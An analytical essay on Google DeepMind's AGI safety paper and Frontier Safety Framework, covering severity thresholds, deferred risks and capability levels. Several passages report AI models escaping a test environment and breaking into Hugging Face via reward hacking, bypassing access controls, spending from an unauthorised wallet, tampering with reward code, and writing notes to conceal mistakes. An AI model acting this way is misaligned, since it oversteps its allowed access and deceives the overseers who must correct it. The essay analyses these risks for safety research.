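# Google DeepMind's case for limiting technical AGI safety work to severe harms

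## What counts as severe harm and why it is treated separately

Google DeepMind has published two documents on how it plans to prevent the largest harms that AI could do. The first is a research plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, in which Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out the technical work they think a developer must do to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) safely. It appeared in April 2025 and has thirty authors, including Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company. The second, the *Frontier Safety Framework*, is a set of protocols for finding and reducing severe risks from the company's most capable models, which the industry calls frontier models. The latest version, 3.1, dates from 17 April 2026 (Google DeepMind, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists three earlier versions, going back to May 2024.

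The paper is a research agenda and states that many of the problems in it remain open. The Framework is a working procedure in which staff test a model for dangerous capabilities and add safeguards if they find any. For misuse, the Framework puts the paper's strategy into practice.

Google DeepMind's blog post launching the paper, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), defines AGI roughly as AI that is as good as people at most kinds of mental work. The paper focuses on a higher level, "Exceptional AGI", the fourth level on a scale that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023. An Exceptional AGI matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah and colleagues chose this level to have something concrete to plan for. They do not claim that severe harm begins there, since different harms depend on different capabilities.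 They find it plausible that powerful AI systems will exist by 2030.

They sort the ways in which AI could do harm into four risk areas:

- Misuse: a user deliberately gets an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment: an AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, where "knowingly" has a very broad sense.
- Mistakes: an AI system causes harm through a short sequence of outputs, without knowing that harm would follow.
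- Structural risks: harm comes out of the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and no single one of them could have prevented it by behaving differently.

The areas can overlap. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company's computers. The areas group harms by the kind of defence that works against them.

Google DeepMind first excludes every harm that is not severe, whatever its source. It then excludes severe harms from mistakes and structural risks, which leaves misuse and misalignment. It justifies the limit to severe harms with a separate argument.

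### A definition without a number

Shah and colleagues define a severe harm as an incident "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". They give no numerical threshold, but they describe both ends of the scale. At the lower end, harms that happen regularly are not severe. A self-driving car crash, for example, does not count because cars with human drivers have fatal crashes all the time. At the upper end are existential risks, which would permanently destroy humanity. Human extinction is the clearest example. They write that society, not Google DeepMind, must decide which harms in between are severe, based on how much risk it will tolerate and what it regards as harm.

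The lower limit is based on how often a harm occurs, which is a little odd in a definition of severity. It usually works because very large disasters are rare. But if AI-run attacks on power grids became monthly events, then on a literal reading they would no longer count as severe, even if each did as much damage as the first. Presumably the idea is that if humanity already lives with a harm, it can survive that harm for long enough to study it. This reading fits the paper's later argument, though the paper does not state it explicitly.

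A company has a decent reason not to decide by itself how many deaths the world can tolerate, but without a figure, outsiders cannot check whether a given harm falls within the plan. Other bodies have named figures, which vary widely.

OpenAI's counterpart to the Frontier Safety Framework is its *Preparedness Framework*. The April 2025 version counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its wider safety work also covers many lesser harms. The threshold may change, since OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used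 the existing framework to classify a new model.

California's legislature set a much lower threshold in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI developers. The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that one incident involving a frontier model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage to property, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary of the enacted text, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Only certain kinds of incident qualify, such as help with making a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control.

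MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier draft of the bill that set the threshold at more than 100 people and also counted harm arising from a "scheme, or course of conduct". By the time the California State Assembly analyzed the bill shortly before passage, the threshold was 50 people and the harm had to come from a single incident.

OpenAI's financial threshold is at least a hundred times California's. An AI-assisted attack that killed 300 people would be a catastrophe under California's SB 53 but not severe harm under OpenAI's definition. Under Google DeepMind's definition, it is unclear whether the attack would count. The California and OpenAI thresholds differ partly because they have different uses. The California law mostly requires developers to publish and report, which costs them little, while OpenAI's definition helps to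 decide when a model needs expensive safeguards. Still, if society is to judge the cases in between, an elected legislature is one way it does so, and California's threshold of 50 casualties is well below what most people would consider significant harm to humanity.

### Why waiting fails for the largest harms

The case for treating severe harm separately starts with the drawbacks of safeguards. A new technology that changes quickly is hard to forecast, so safety measures and regulations that come too early can miss the real danger and still reduce the benefits. Shah and colleagues give the example of airline deregulation, which had large economic benefits and, according to the research they cite, no adverse effect on safety.

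The deregulation of American airlines in 1978 is hardly evidence that early safety measures backfire, because it freed fares, routes and market entry but left the government's safety rules in force. It is evidence that economic regulation can be costly. The general point about forecasting does not depend on this example.

The paper therefore concludes that, for many risks, most progress on safety should come from a strategy it calls "observe and mitigate". A developer releases the technology in stages of increasing scope. At each stage, it looks for harm by monitoring use, collecting incident reports and paying outsiders who find flaws. When a harm appears, the developer adds a stricter safeguard suited to it. The strategy still allows for some precautions from the start.

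This strategy depends on somebody suffering the harm that supplies the evidence. That is bearable for most harms, but not for those where even the first incident would be intolerable. Google DeepMind gives the example of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Its scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They could not explode a bomb to find out, so they had to rule out the danger beforehand by theoretical analysis. Severe harms from AI call for the same precautionary approach, in which developers prepare defences against a harm that has never occurred. This approach creates an "evidence dilemma", because people must choose the defences before they have good evidence about the danger.

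In a footnote, Google DeepMind writes that severe risks need a "radically different mitigation approach" from most others, because nobody can wait to see them happen before deciding what to do. This is its reason for covering only severe risks in the paper, and it adds that other risks are important too. The paper therefore leaves out everyday harms because they call for a different approach, not because they are trivial.

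An example with invented numbers shows how much the size of the harm matters. Suppose engineers need to see 20 incidents before they understand a failure well enough to fix it. Suppose also that the developer could pay $1 billion in advance for a safeguard that has only a one in ten chance of working, because nobody has seen the failure yet.

| Invented figures | Small failure | Severe failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
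| Loss per incident | $1 million | $500 billion |
| Loss before the fix arrives | $20 million | $10 trillion |
| Average saving from the early safeguard | $2 million | $1 trillion |
| Cost of the early safeguard | $1 billion | $1 billion |

The early safeguard saves a thousand times what it costs when the failure is severe. It costs 500 times what it saves on average when the failure is small, so the developer does better to wait and learn in that case.

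In the table, the failure is certain to occur if nobody prevents it. If it is uncertain, the severe case still favours precaution as long as the chance of failure is above one in a thousand. Below that, the money is better spent elsewhere. The size of a possible harm therefore cannot settle by itself how much precaution is worth, and the authors accept this in effect when they put off the more speculative risks. However, a dollar figure understates the most extreme harms, because extinction would leave nobody to learn from the failure.

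### Objections to the line

The definition counts incidents one at a time, so it leaves out harms that are small individually but enormous in total. Road crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025, according to the World Health Organization's latest count (*Road deaths fall by 21% globally*, 2026). No ordinary crash comes near any of the thresholds above, but the yearly total is hundreds of times the low end of OpenAI's threshold. If AI systems did damage a little at a time in many places, the paper's plan would not cover it, however large the total.

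The best reply is that these are the harms people can reduce through observation, because they leave a record to learn from. Road safety partly supports this, since deaths fell without anyone having to foresee the first crash. The global road death rate fell by 21% between 2011 and 2025 while the number of vehicles grew by more than a billion, and ten countries halved their road deaths in the decade to 2021.

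But the reply holds only where people act on the record. In the same period, the rate did not change in the Americas and rose by 17% in WHO's African region, even though it is well known how to make roads safer. The reply also assumes that there are incidents to record. Some harms build up without incidents, and many of these are structural risks, which the authors exclude for other reasons.

A second difficulty comes from the paper's account of misalignment. Shah and colleagues use the word for much more than a machine plotting against its makers. In their detailed definition, an AI system's behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor in the system or its training that researchers could in principle detect, even if the system cannot put it into words.

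One of their examples is software that rejects loan applications from minority groups more often than others because part of the model changes its assessment based on the applicant's protected status. Another is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In a study they cite, users said whether they liked or disliked an argument and asked the model to comment on it. The model's assessment matched the user's view 80% of the time, possibly because human raters had given higher scores in training to answers they agreed with.

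Neither of these is a severe harm, but both belong to the same risk area as a system that deliberately disempowers people. DeepMind says its four risk areas apply to harms from AI in general. It also describes a path from the small failure to a graver one. In a 2024 experiment, Denison and colleagues trained models in settings that left room for minor cheating, such as sycophancy. The models occasionally went on to tamper with their own code to change how the training rewarded them.

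In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a security test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names reward hacking as a primary cause. Reward hacking is an old and usually minor fault in which a model earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who sees reason to believe that scoring programs had rewarded undetected cheating in earlier training and so made cheating more likely. If large failures grow out of small ones like this, researchers who attend only to severe harms may start too late.

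In a passage on misuse in the launch post, Dragan and colleagues write that insight into present-day harms helps the company understand severe harms and how to prevent them. On this view, the limit determines which harms the plan has to prevent, and researchers can still study smaller ones as evidence. The paper also separates the two because its everyday examples involve models with short-horizon goals, where misalignment is easier to identify and correct. A system that pursues a long-horizon goal may hide what it is doing from its overseers, and then a developer who waits to observe the problem may never see it.

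This is enough to defend the limit, but the footnote's "radically different" looks too strong, because the techniques for severe and lesser harms overlap a good deal. The paper's main remedies for misalignment are better oversight of a model's outputs and training on a wider range of situations, and both should help against sycophancy as well as deception. Severity does change when the work is done and how much assurance a developer needs before going ahead. It also justifies a second layer of defence, monitoring and access control, in case training fails.

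The Hugging Face break-in raises a third problem, because it suggests that developers can observe something useful before a severe harm occurs. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", and the harm the company has reported from it is far below its own threshold of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. The same is true of the cases of agent misbehaviour OpenAI has published since. Forlini reported that there were 19 of these by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. In one, a model got round the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. In both cases the model's written reasoning contained doubts about whether the action was permissible, but the model went ahead.

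OpenAI reacted much as "observe and mitigate" would recommend, by blocking live internet access during training and evaluation, improving the automated grading, and extending its monitoring. By late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had gone further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind much of this behaviour. Lesser incidents had moved the company towards precaution against more serious ones, so the choice between observing and taking precautions is less stark than the Manhattan Project example makes it seem.

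Shah and colleagues can accept much of this. They assume that AI capabilities will not make large sudden jumps as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually, and they infer that developers can test their defences and find the flaws as capabilities improve. But they cannot rely on anyone noticing the warning in time. Constantin reported that OpenAI had underestimated what the model that escaped in July could do, and so was not monitoring it. One of OpenAI's teams had seen some of the forbidden behaviour in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not recognise its importance.

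Disclosure is no more dependable. OpenAI's disclosure scheme is voluntary, as Forlini noted in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026). One of the first six cases involved a model in training that wrote notes for its own later work, with instructions to conceal mistakes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, cautions in its catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* that companies may have failed to catch or report much more severe incidents than those it lists.

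All four cases that OpenAI added in October had happened in June, and the company did not learn of three of them until August or September. A severe failure with the same causes could have happened during these delays.

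## Why mistakes, structural risks and superintelligence are left out

A harm can meet Google DeepMind's definition of severe and still fall outside its plan. Shah and colleagues put off any risk that depends on capabilities they cannot yet foresee, because there is too little evidence to work with. They leave out mistakes because ordinary safety practice should catch the worst ones, and structural risks because a single developer can do little about them.

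### Waiting for evidence

The evidence dilemma gets worse the further ahead a developer looks, and the developer may spend years on a defence that turns out to be infeasible, disproportionate or unnecessary. Shah and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should work now on risks that foreseeable improvements in AI could bring about, and defer work on risks that need capabilities not yet on the horizon until they know more. By then the worry may have proved unfounded. If not, defences are much easier to design once people know how the capability arises.

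The authors apply this rule to several familiar worries:

| In the plan | Deferred |
| --- | --- |
| Goal misgeneralisation: training leaves a model with an unintended goal, which shows up in new situations | Goal drift: a model's goals change as it reasons and learns in use |
| AI systems doing the same kinds of AI research as people | AI systems editing their own weights, the numbers that store what they have learned |
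| Skills and concepts somewhat beyond those of human overseers | New risks from superintelligence |

Goal misgeneralisation could occur in a coding system rewarded whenever its code goes into use. The system might learn to get code accepted rather than to write good code, and nobody would notice until it found another way to get code accepted. It would have had that goal since the end of training. Goal drift happens after training, when a model reasons its way to new concepts that change what its old goal means. Safety training might then stop working, because the developers trained a model that thought differently.

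AI systems that do AI research could sabotage it, and Shah and colleagues treat this as ordinary misalignment, which the plan covers. The harder problem is that such systems could speed up progress so much that new capabilities arrive before anyone has defences for them. Shah and colleagues propose using AI to speed up safety research as well, but leave the details for later because those depend on what future systems are good at.

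Google DeepMind defers superintelligence because it would probably have capabilities that nobody has thought of yet. It expects people to deal with superintelligence by "bootstrapping", in which AI systems that are already aligned design and align the next ones. Only the plan's first line of defence, training an aligned model, makes this possible. The second line, monitoring and access control, can stop a misaligned model from doing severe harm, but it cannot make that model do its best to align its successor. Sabotage of that research would also be hard to detect. So if a developer ends up with models that it can contain but not trust, the plan gives it no way to move on to more powerful ones.

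### Smooth progress, short notice

Putting off work on a risk is safe only if researchers can see the risk coming before it does harm. Shah and colleagues therefore rely on an assumption they call approximate continuity, which is that AI capabilities will not jump unless the inputs (computing power, data and research effort) jump too. Surprises are tolerable as long as they are not too large, frequent or general. A model that suddenly gets good at one narrow task, for example, will probably lack other skills it would need to do serious damage.

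DeepMind's evidence that AI capabilities grow gradually with computing power is decent but not conclusive. One study it cites predicted scores on broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Another predicted a model's average performance on 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of that model's computing power. DeepMind also searched for tasks on which a larger model had leapt from guessing to over 90% accuracy. It found only a few, and the two it describes each involved about ten times more computing power. DeepMind admits that if outsiders discovered a technique that made existing models much more capable, users would suddenly have abilities that no safety test had covered.

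Reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step, are a partial test of the assumption of approximate continuity. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. They predicted text about equally well after the first stage of training, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability metrics and attributes it to reasoning models. In a recent comment on the forum thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each doubled their rate of progress once, at different times, and that progress was roughly steady before and after. If so, a new training method made progress faster without producing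 a leap. That fits approximate continuity fairly well, although outsiders know much more about when models were released than about the inputs behind them.

The decision to defer goal drift is harder to defend. Shah and colleagues deferred it partly because models seemed weak at learning new things while in use. They cited ARC-AGI, a benchmark of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. Its makers designed it to be easy for people and hard for AI. But OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on it in December 2024, four months before the paper appeared, and 87.5% with much more computing power. The makers released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. By February 2026, Google reported that its Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6% on that version.

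ARC-AGI is therefore no longer a reason to think that goal drift is far off. The scores do not show that goal drift happens either, because OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public puzzles, and inferring a puzzle's rule is very different from rethinking one's goals. The authors also argued that current model architectures limit how much step-by-step reasoning a model can do, which does not depend on ARC-AGI. Still, they wrote that developers must keep watching this ability to notice when goal drift becomes plausible, though they named no score or other sign that would show it had.

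Approximate continuity also doesn't guarantee that progress will be slow in calendar time. Google DeepMind expects that automated research could make progress very fast, and claims only that it will stay smooth relative to inputs. This caveat matters because pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, has recently begun to fall faster. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) gives OpenAI's record of this loss for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of that record for METR, reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. At the new rate, an improvement that used to take a year takes about seven weeks.

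This does not mean researchers have a seventh of the time they thought they had. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader measures of capability show no such break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use several tokens (words or pieces of words) of output. Loss can also understate progress because it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

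The speed-up may also be a one-off. The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. If so, progress did not jump relative to inputs. But anyone waiting for a warning would still have had little notice, because the inputs built up out of public view and the results arrived within months.

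So the deferral rule depends heavily on Shah and colleagues' condition that safety research speeds up along with everything else. Rohin Shah, the lead author, defended this in a December 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin. He said that everyday alignment research looks much like capabilities research, so an AI system that accelerates one should accelerate the other, provided companies are willing to spend computing power on it. He conceded that the two differ more today than they will later.

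Pachocki has proposed a way to make companies meet this condition. As Kaplan describes it, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Lorica reports that Anthropic sees two problems with a limit on pretraining. Companies could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment difficulties of its own, and they could use the pause to find better training methods. Even so, the proposal would give developers a reason to stop if safety research fell behind, which the deferral rule alone does not.

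### Mistakes

Google DeepMind leaves out mistakes because it thinks they are much less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment. Whether a harm counts as a mistake depends on where the reason for it lies. For example, an AI assistant might tell a joke about death that would normally be funny to a user who is at a funeral and has not said so. The harm depends on a fact about the outside world that the system never received. Shah and colleagues call this an extrinsic reason, and so they class the joke as a mistake.

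Misalignment instead occurs for intrinsic reasons, which lie in the system or its training. If the user had mentioned the funeral and the model had registered this but joked anyway, the same joke would presumably count as misalignment.

The distinction between misalignment and mistakes matters because they need different remedies. An overseer who knew everything a model knew, and judged it correctly, could catch any misaligned output. But that overseer would still miss the danger if the model designed a new compound with destructive properties that neither of them knew about.

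The authors expect mistakes to be catastrophic only rarely, for two reasons. First, ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and it should work about as well on AI mistakes. They grant that this is partly because only very large harms count as severe. Second, they argue that where attackers are a danger, people have built defences against deliberate sabotage, which should also withstand accidents.

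The argument about attackers is weaker than it looks. Many defences keep out people without permission or look for suspicious behaviour, but an AI agent that makes an honest mistake has permission and does nothing suspicious. In one of the paper's examples, an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. A physical cut-out on the line would prevent this, but access controls would not, since operating the grid is the agent's job. The comparison with human error is also incomplete, because human operators tend to make different mistakes at different times, whereas thousands of copies of one model could make the same mistake on the same day.

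Shah and colleagues admit two exceptions. The first is that an AI system doing original science might develop something dangerous without realising it. Their example is mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. Scientists have already warned against it. The second is military use, where the stakes are extreme and competition may push armed forces to deploy AI despite the risk.

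The authors' remedies fit everyday mistakes better than these two cases. They suggest making AI more capable, keeping it out of extreme-stakes settings, automatically checking its actions before it takes them, and deploying it in stages. More capable systems would understand more of the dangers, but they would also make more discoveries. An automatic check can keep a data centre's cooling system within known limits, but nobody knows the limits for an unknown technology. Staged deployment is close to "observe and mitigate", which they reject for severe harms.

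The remaining safeguard against mistakes is to keep AI out of the most dangerous settings. For nuclear weapons, the paper cites a statement by the leaders of the United States and China that humans should control the decision to use them. This safeguard is sensible, but it is an agreement between governments rather than a technical measure. If competition makes military mistakes likely, the problem is also partly structural, and the plan excludes both mistakes and structural risks.

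### Structural risks

Structural risks are a much larger category. Shah and colleagues give a long list of examples and add that some may not be severe:

- AI companions and entertainment draw people away from more genuine relationships and pursuits.
- People lose their sense of achievement as AI does more of their work.
- Misinformation and inequality weaken democracies, while AI surveillance makes dictatorships more stable.
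- Everyone relies on the same assistant for moral decisions, which fixes society's values in place.
- AI makes it easier to attack a country and deny it, which upsets the balance between attack and defence.

The paper leaves these risks out because each needs its own approach, often involving new norms or institutions that an AI developer cannot create. What counts as a solution may also be a political question. Anca Dragan, one of the paper's authors, makes a similar four-way division in her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, where she calls systemic risks "really hard".

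This division of labour is reasonable for a technical paper, though it fits some of the examples better than others. No AI company can settle the balance of power between states. But a company with a very popular assistant does decide how that assistant answers moral questions, even if it cannot decide how many people rely on it.

The exclusion matters most for loss of control, which many people regard as the central danger of advanced AI. The first *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio and colleagues published in 2025, divides loss of control into three kinds, and Shah and colleagues assign each to a different risk area. They class it as misuse if somebody deliberately sets an AI system to escape human control, and as misalignment if a system undermines human control without anybody having intended it. The plan covers both of these active kinds. It leaves out passive loss of control,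 in which people gradually hand over decisions until they no longer have any real control, because Shah and colleagues class that as a structural risk.

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that passive loss of control could be just as permanent as the active kind. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does this work more cheaply, that need weakens. Each step can be a sensible choice by a company or ministry under competitive pressure, and no AI system has to deceive anyone or seize power. The effects also reinforce each other, since those who gain wealth from AI can use that wealth to shape the rules. Eventually people might have too little influence left to reverse the process.

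Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related distinction in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). A decisive catastrophe is a single overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative one builds up from smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecurity and economic disruption, which weaken a society's resilience until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived. A list of severe incidents would include that shock but omit most of the harms that led to the collapse.

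These arguments are speculative. Nobody has observed a society losing control in this way, and people may notice the trend and resist it, as they have resisted other concentrations of power. But the risk of deceptive AI disempowering humanity is also speculative, and Shah and colleagues say it concerns them most and devote a large part of their plan to it. Lack of evidence therefore cannot be the reason for treating the two risks differently.

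The authors also argue that slow harms are less worrying because structural causes act over long periods, so in principle there is plenty of time to counteract them. Kulveit and colleagues argue against this point, predicting that people will lose the means to respond during that time. The claim that there is plenty of time is also hard to reconcile with the DeepMind paper's own view that automated research could greatly accelerate progress. Institutions might then have only a few years to respond to decades of change.

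Rohin Shah seems to share this concern. In the same interview, where he spoke for himself and not for Google, he told Wiblin that governance may not keep up even if safety research does. Governance needs different skills from AI research, and the people who do it may not want to use AI to go faster. He said speeding up governance is one of two things he would work on if he had to change careers.

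### Governance and the trade-off between misuse and misalignment

Governance also affects misuse and misalignment, the two areas that the plan keeps. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that reducing one of these risks can increase the other. A misaligned artificial general intelligence might take control from humanity. Aligning it reduces that risk, but also makes it obey its operators reliably enough that they could use it to take control themselves. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that alignment methods that do not raise the risk of misuse are possible in principle, but that many current ones plausibly raise it. They conclude that technical safeguards and especially good governance are essential.

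Shah and colleagues want models to follow the developer's intent, not every user's, so a model that refuses to help a terrorist is both aligned and hard to misuse. Restricting access to the model's weights should also stop a thief or a rogue employee. But these protections work only if the developer's intentions are good. In the paper, misuse and misalignment both mean harm that goes against the developer's intent, and structural risks are harms that nobody intends. A company that deliberately used its own AI to seize power would fit none of these categories. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their risk areas are not exhaustive, but this is a large gap, and a developer is badly placed to fill it alone.

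Making society more resilient can also reduce the damage. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that this is the most neglected defence against AI risks. DeepMind's plan includes a little of it under misuse, such as using AI to patch vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure quickly, but has no comparable measures against a slow loss of human influence.

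Shah and colleagues acknowledge that technical work is not enough. They call governance "equally if not more important" and note that one careful developer achieves little if attackers can switch to a less secure competitor's model. They also expect alignment research to help governments. If developers can train models to meet almost any target, a regulator can require behaviour that is hard to define exactly, such as not manipulating voters. This would give regulators a useful tool they lack today, but the same techniques would also work for targets chosen by a government that wants to stay in power.

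## How the Frontier Safety Framework applies the limit

The Frontier Safety Framework turns the idea of severe harm into thresholds that Google's staff can test a model against before release. The main type of threshold is the Critical Capability Level (CCL), at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 added the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), a lower threshold for risks of harm that is significant but not severe. The word "significant" is a little confusing here, since the 2025 paper used "significantly harm humanity" to define severe harm.

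### From a path to harm to a threshold

Google DeepMind sets CCLs in the four areas where it considers future models most likely to do serious damage: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and machine learning research and development (ML R&D) together with misalignment. In each area, its staff write specific scenarios and trace the main foreseeable paths to severe harm. A CCL is the minimal set of capabilities that a model would need to cause that harm.

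Suppose a small group planning an attack has to get through five stages and would fail at two of them without AI. A model that can help with only one of those two is below the CCL, however good it is at everything else, because the group would still fail at the other. This procedure depends on Google's list of paths to the harm, so it underestimates the model's danger if there is a way round the remaining obstacle that nobody at Google has thought of.

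| Threshold | What the model can do | Recommended security level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CCL: CBRN uplift 1 | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
| CCL: cyber uplift 1 | Helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
| CCL: harmful manipulation 1 (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, adding expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
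| CCL: ML R&D acceleration 1 | Has sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | 3 |
| CCL: ML R&D automation 1 | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 |
| TCL: CBRN uplift | Helps the same people enough to create a material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm | None given |
| TCL: stealth and situational awareness | Understands its setting and evades basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control | None given |

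The security levels describe how well a developer protects a model's weights from theft and tampering. They follow a scale from the research organisation RAND, except for 2+, which is Google's own. Level 2+ is RAND's level 2 with added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

Google recommends only security level 2+ for a model that is good at cyberattacks, even though a state might well want to steal it. Its reasons are that automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage, and that stronger security would slow innovation. For manipulation, it argues that the harm would come more slowly and that society has defences of its own. Both arguments depend on people adapting after something has gone wrong, which is closer to "observe and mitigate" than to the precaution the paper calls for.

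Staff normally assess a new frontier model before its first release outside Google. They run "early warning evaluations", which are tests built around the scenarios, and give the model the kinds of tools and computing power that users might add. A later version gets another full assessment only if its added capabilities could undermine the earlier finding that the risks were acceptable.

Each CCL also has an alert threshold slightly below it. Once a model crosses the alert threshold, Google might reach the CCL before the next assessment. The threshold's usefulness depends on the paper's assumption of approximate continuity, because it gives no advance warning if capabilities jump past both the threshold and the CCL between two assessments. If progress becomes too fast for the alert thresholds to give enough warning, Google DeepMind plans to test more often or adjust them.

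After an alert, staff judge how near the model is to the CCL and draw up a response plan, usually to add safeguards. If the model is still far from the CCL and they find its risks acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind had suggested extra testing for that case. Changing a threshold that triggered an alert too early is sensible, but outsiders cannot tell whether the change is well-founded or just convenient unless Google DeepMind publishes its reasons.

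### A model between the two CBRN thresholds

Suppose a model could help an untrained group carry out a chemical attack that kills dozens of people, but could not help with anything that would kill thousands. These numbers are invented, because the Framework gives none. Staff test the model in all four areas before release and find that it crosses the CBRN TCL but no other threshold.

In the other three areas, Google treats the risk as acceptable without further work, because the model lacks abilities that the harmful scenarios require. For CBRN, it has to add safeguards, which might include training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, verifying users' identities and banning accounts. Staff then test whether an attacker could get round the safeguards, and they estimate the remaining risk in a "residual risk assessment". The model can go to outside users only after what the Framework calls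 "the appropriate governance function" accepts that risk. Google must also judge that the model's weights are secure enough. Meanwhile, its own staff can use the model and continue training it without the deployment safeguards.

A safety case is an argument, in a form others can assess, that safeguards have reduced a severe risk to an acceptable level. Google does not need to write one here because the model is below the CBRN CCL, but staff do need a response plan if the model has crossed the alert threshold.

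Now suppose further training makes the model much better at chemistry, and Google reassesses it and finds that it has reached the CCL. Google must then add a safety case to the residual risk assessment, and the recommended security level becomes 2+. Google can still accept weaker security if, for example, it matches the protection others give to similar models, or if the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. Google "aims" to inform governments if the model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

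Under version 3.0, the original model would have needed none of this CBRN work. It reached no CCL, so Google would have considered its level of severe risk acceptable. Google applied some safeguards to models below the CCLs, but the Framework did not require them for release.

### How the scope grew

Google DeepMind's introduction to the first version, from May 2024, listed CCLs for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and ML R&D. Version 2.0 followed in February 2025, two months before the paper, and added deceptive alignment, according to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2025) also announced recommended security levels for the CCLs in its post on that version.

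Version 3.0 of the framework added harmful manipulation in September 2025. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the addition built on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people. The new area covers someone misusing a persuasive model, so it fits the paper's limit. It does not cover a popular assistant that gradually changes what people believe without anyone intending it, which the paper would class as a structural risk.

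Misalignment was still only an exploratory part of version 3.0. Google DeepMind described two levels of "instrumental reasoning" but marked them as illustrative and set no conditions for release. At level 1, a model could get around basic oversight well enough that Google could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control. At level 2, Google could not rule this out even while monitoring the model's relevant outputs, including its written reasoning. Google DeepMind proposed future research as the response to level 2.

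Version 3.1 defines the stealth and situational awareness TCL in almost the same words as level 1. This made the threshold more useful, because a model that reaches it now needs periodic risk assessments that also cover risky uses inside Google. But it also moved the threshold from the severe category to the significant one. Version 3.1 dropped level 2, and the only CCLs left in the combined area concern AI research. A model that could evade monitoring of its reasoning, but did not greatly help with AI research, would therefore not need a safety case. The periodic assessment might catch the problem, since it can take account of both the model's capabilities and Google's defences, but this is a weak requirement for the risk that worries Shah and colleagues most.

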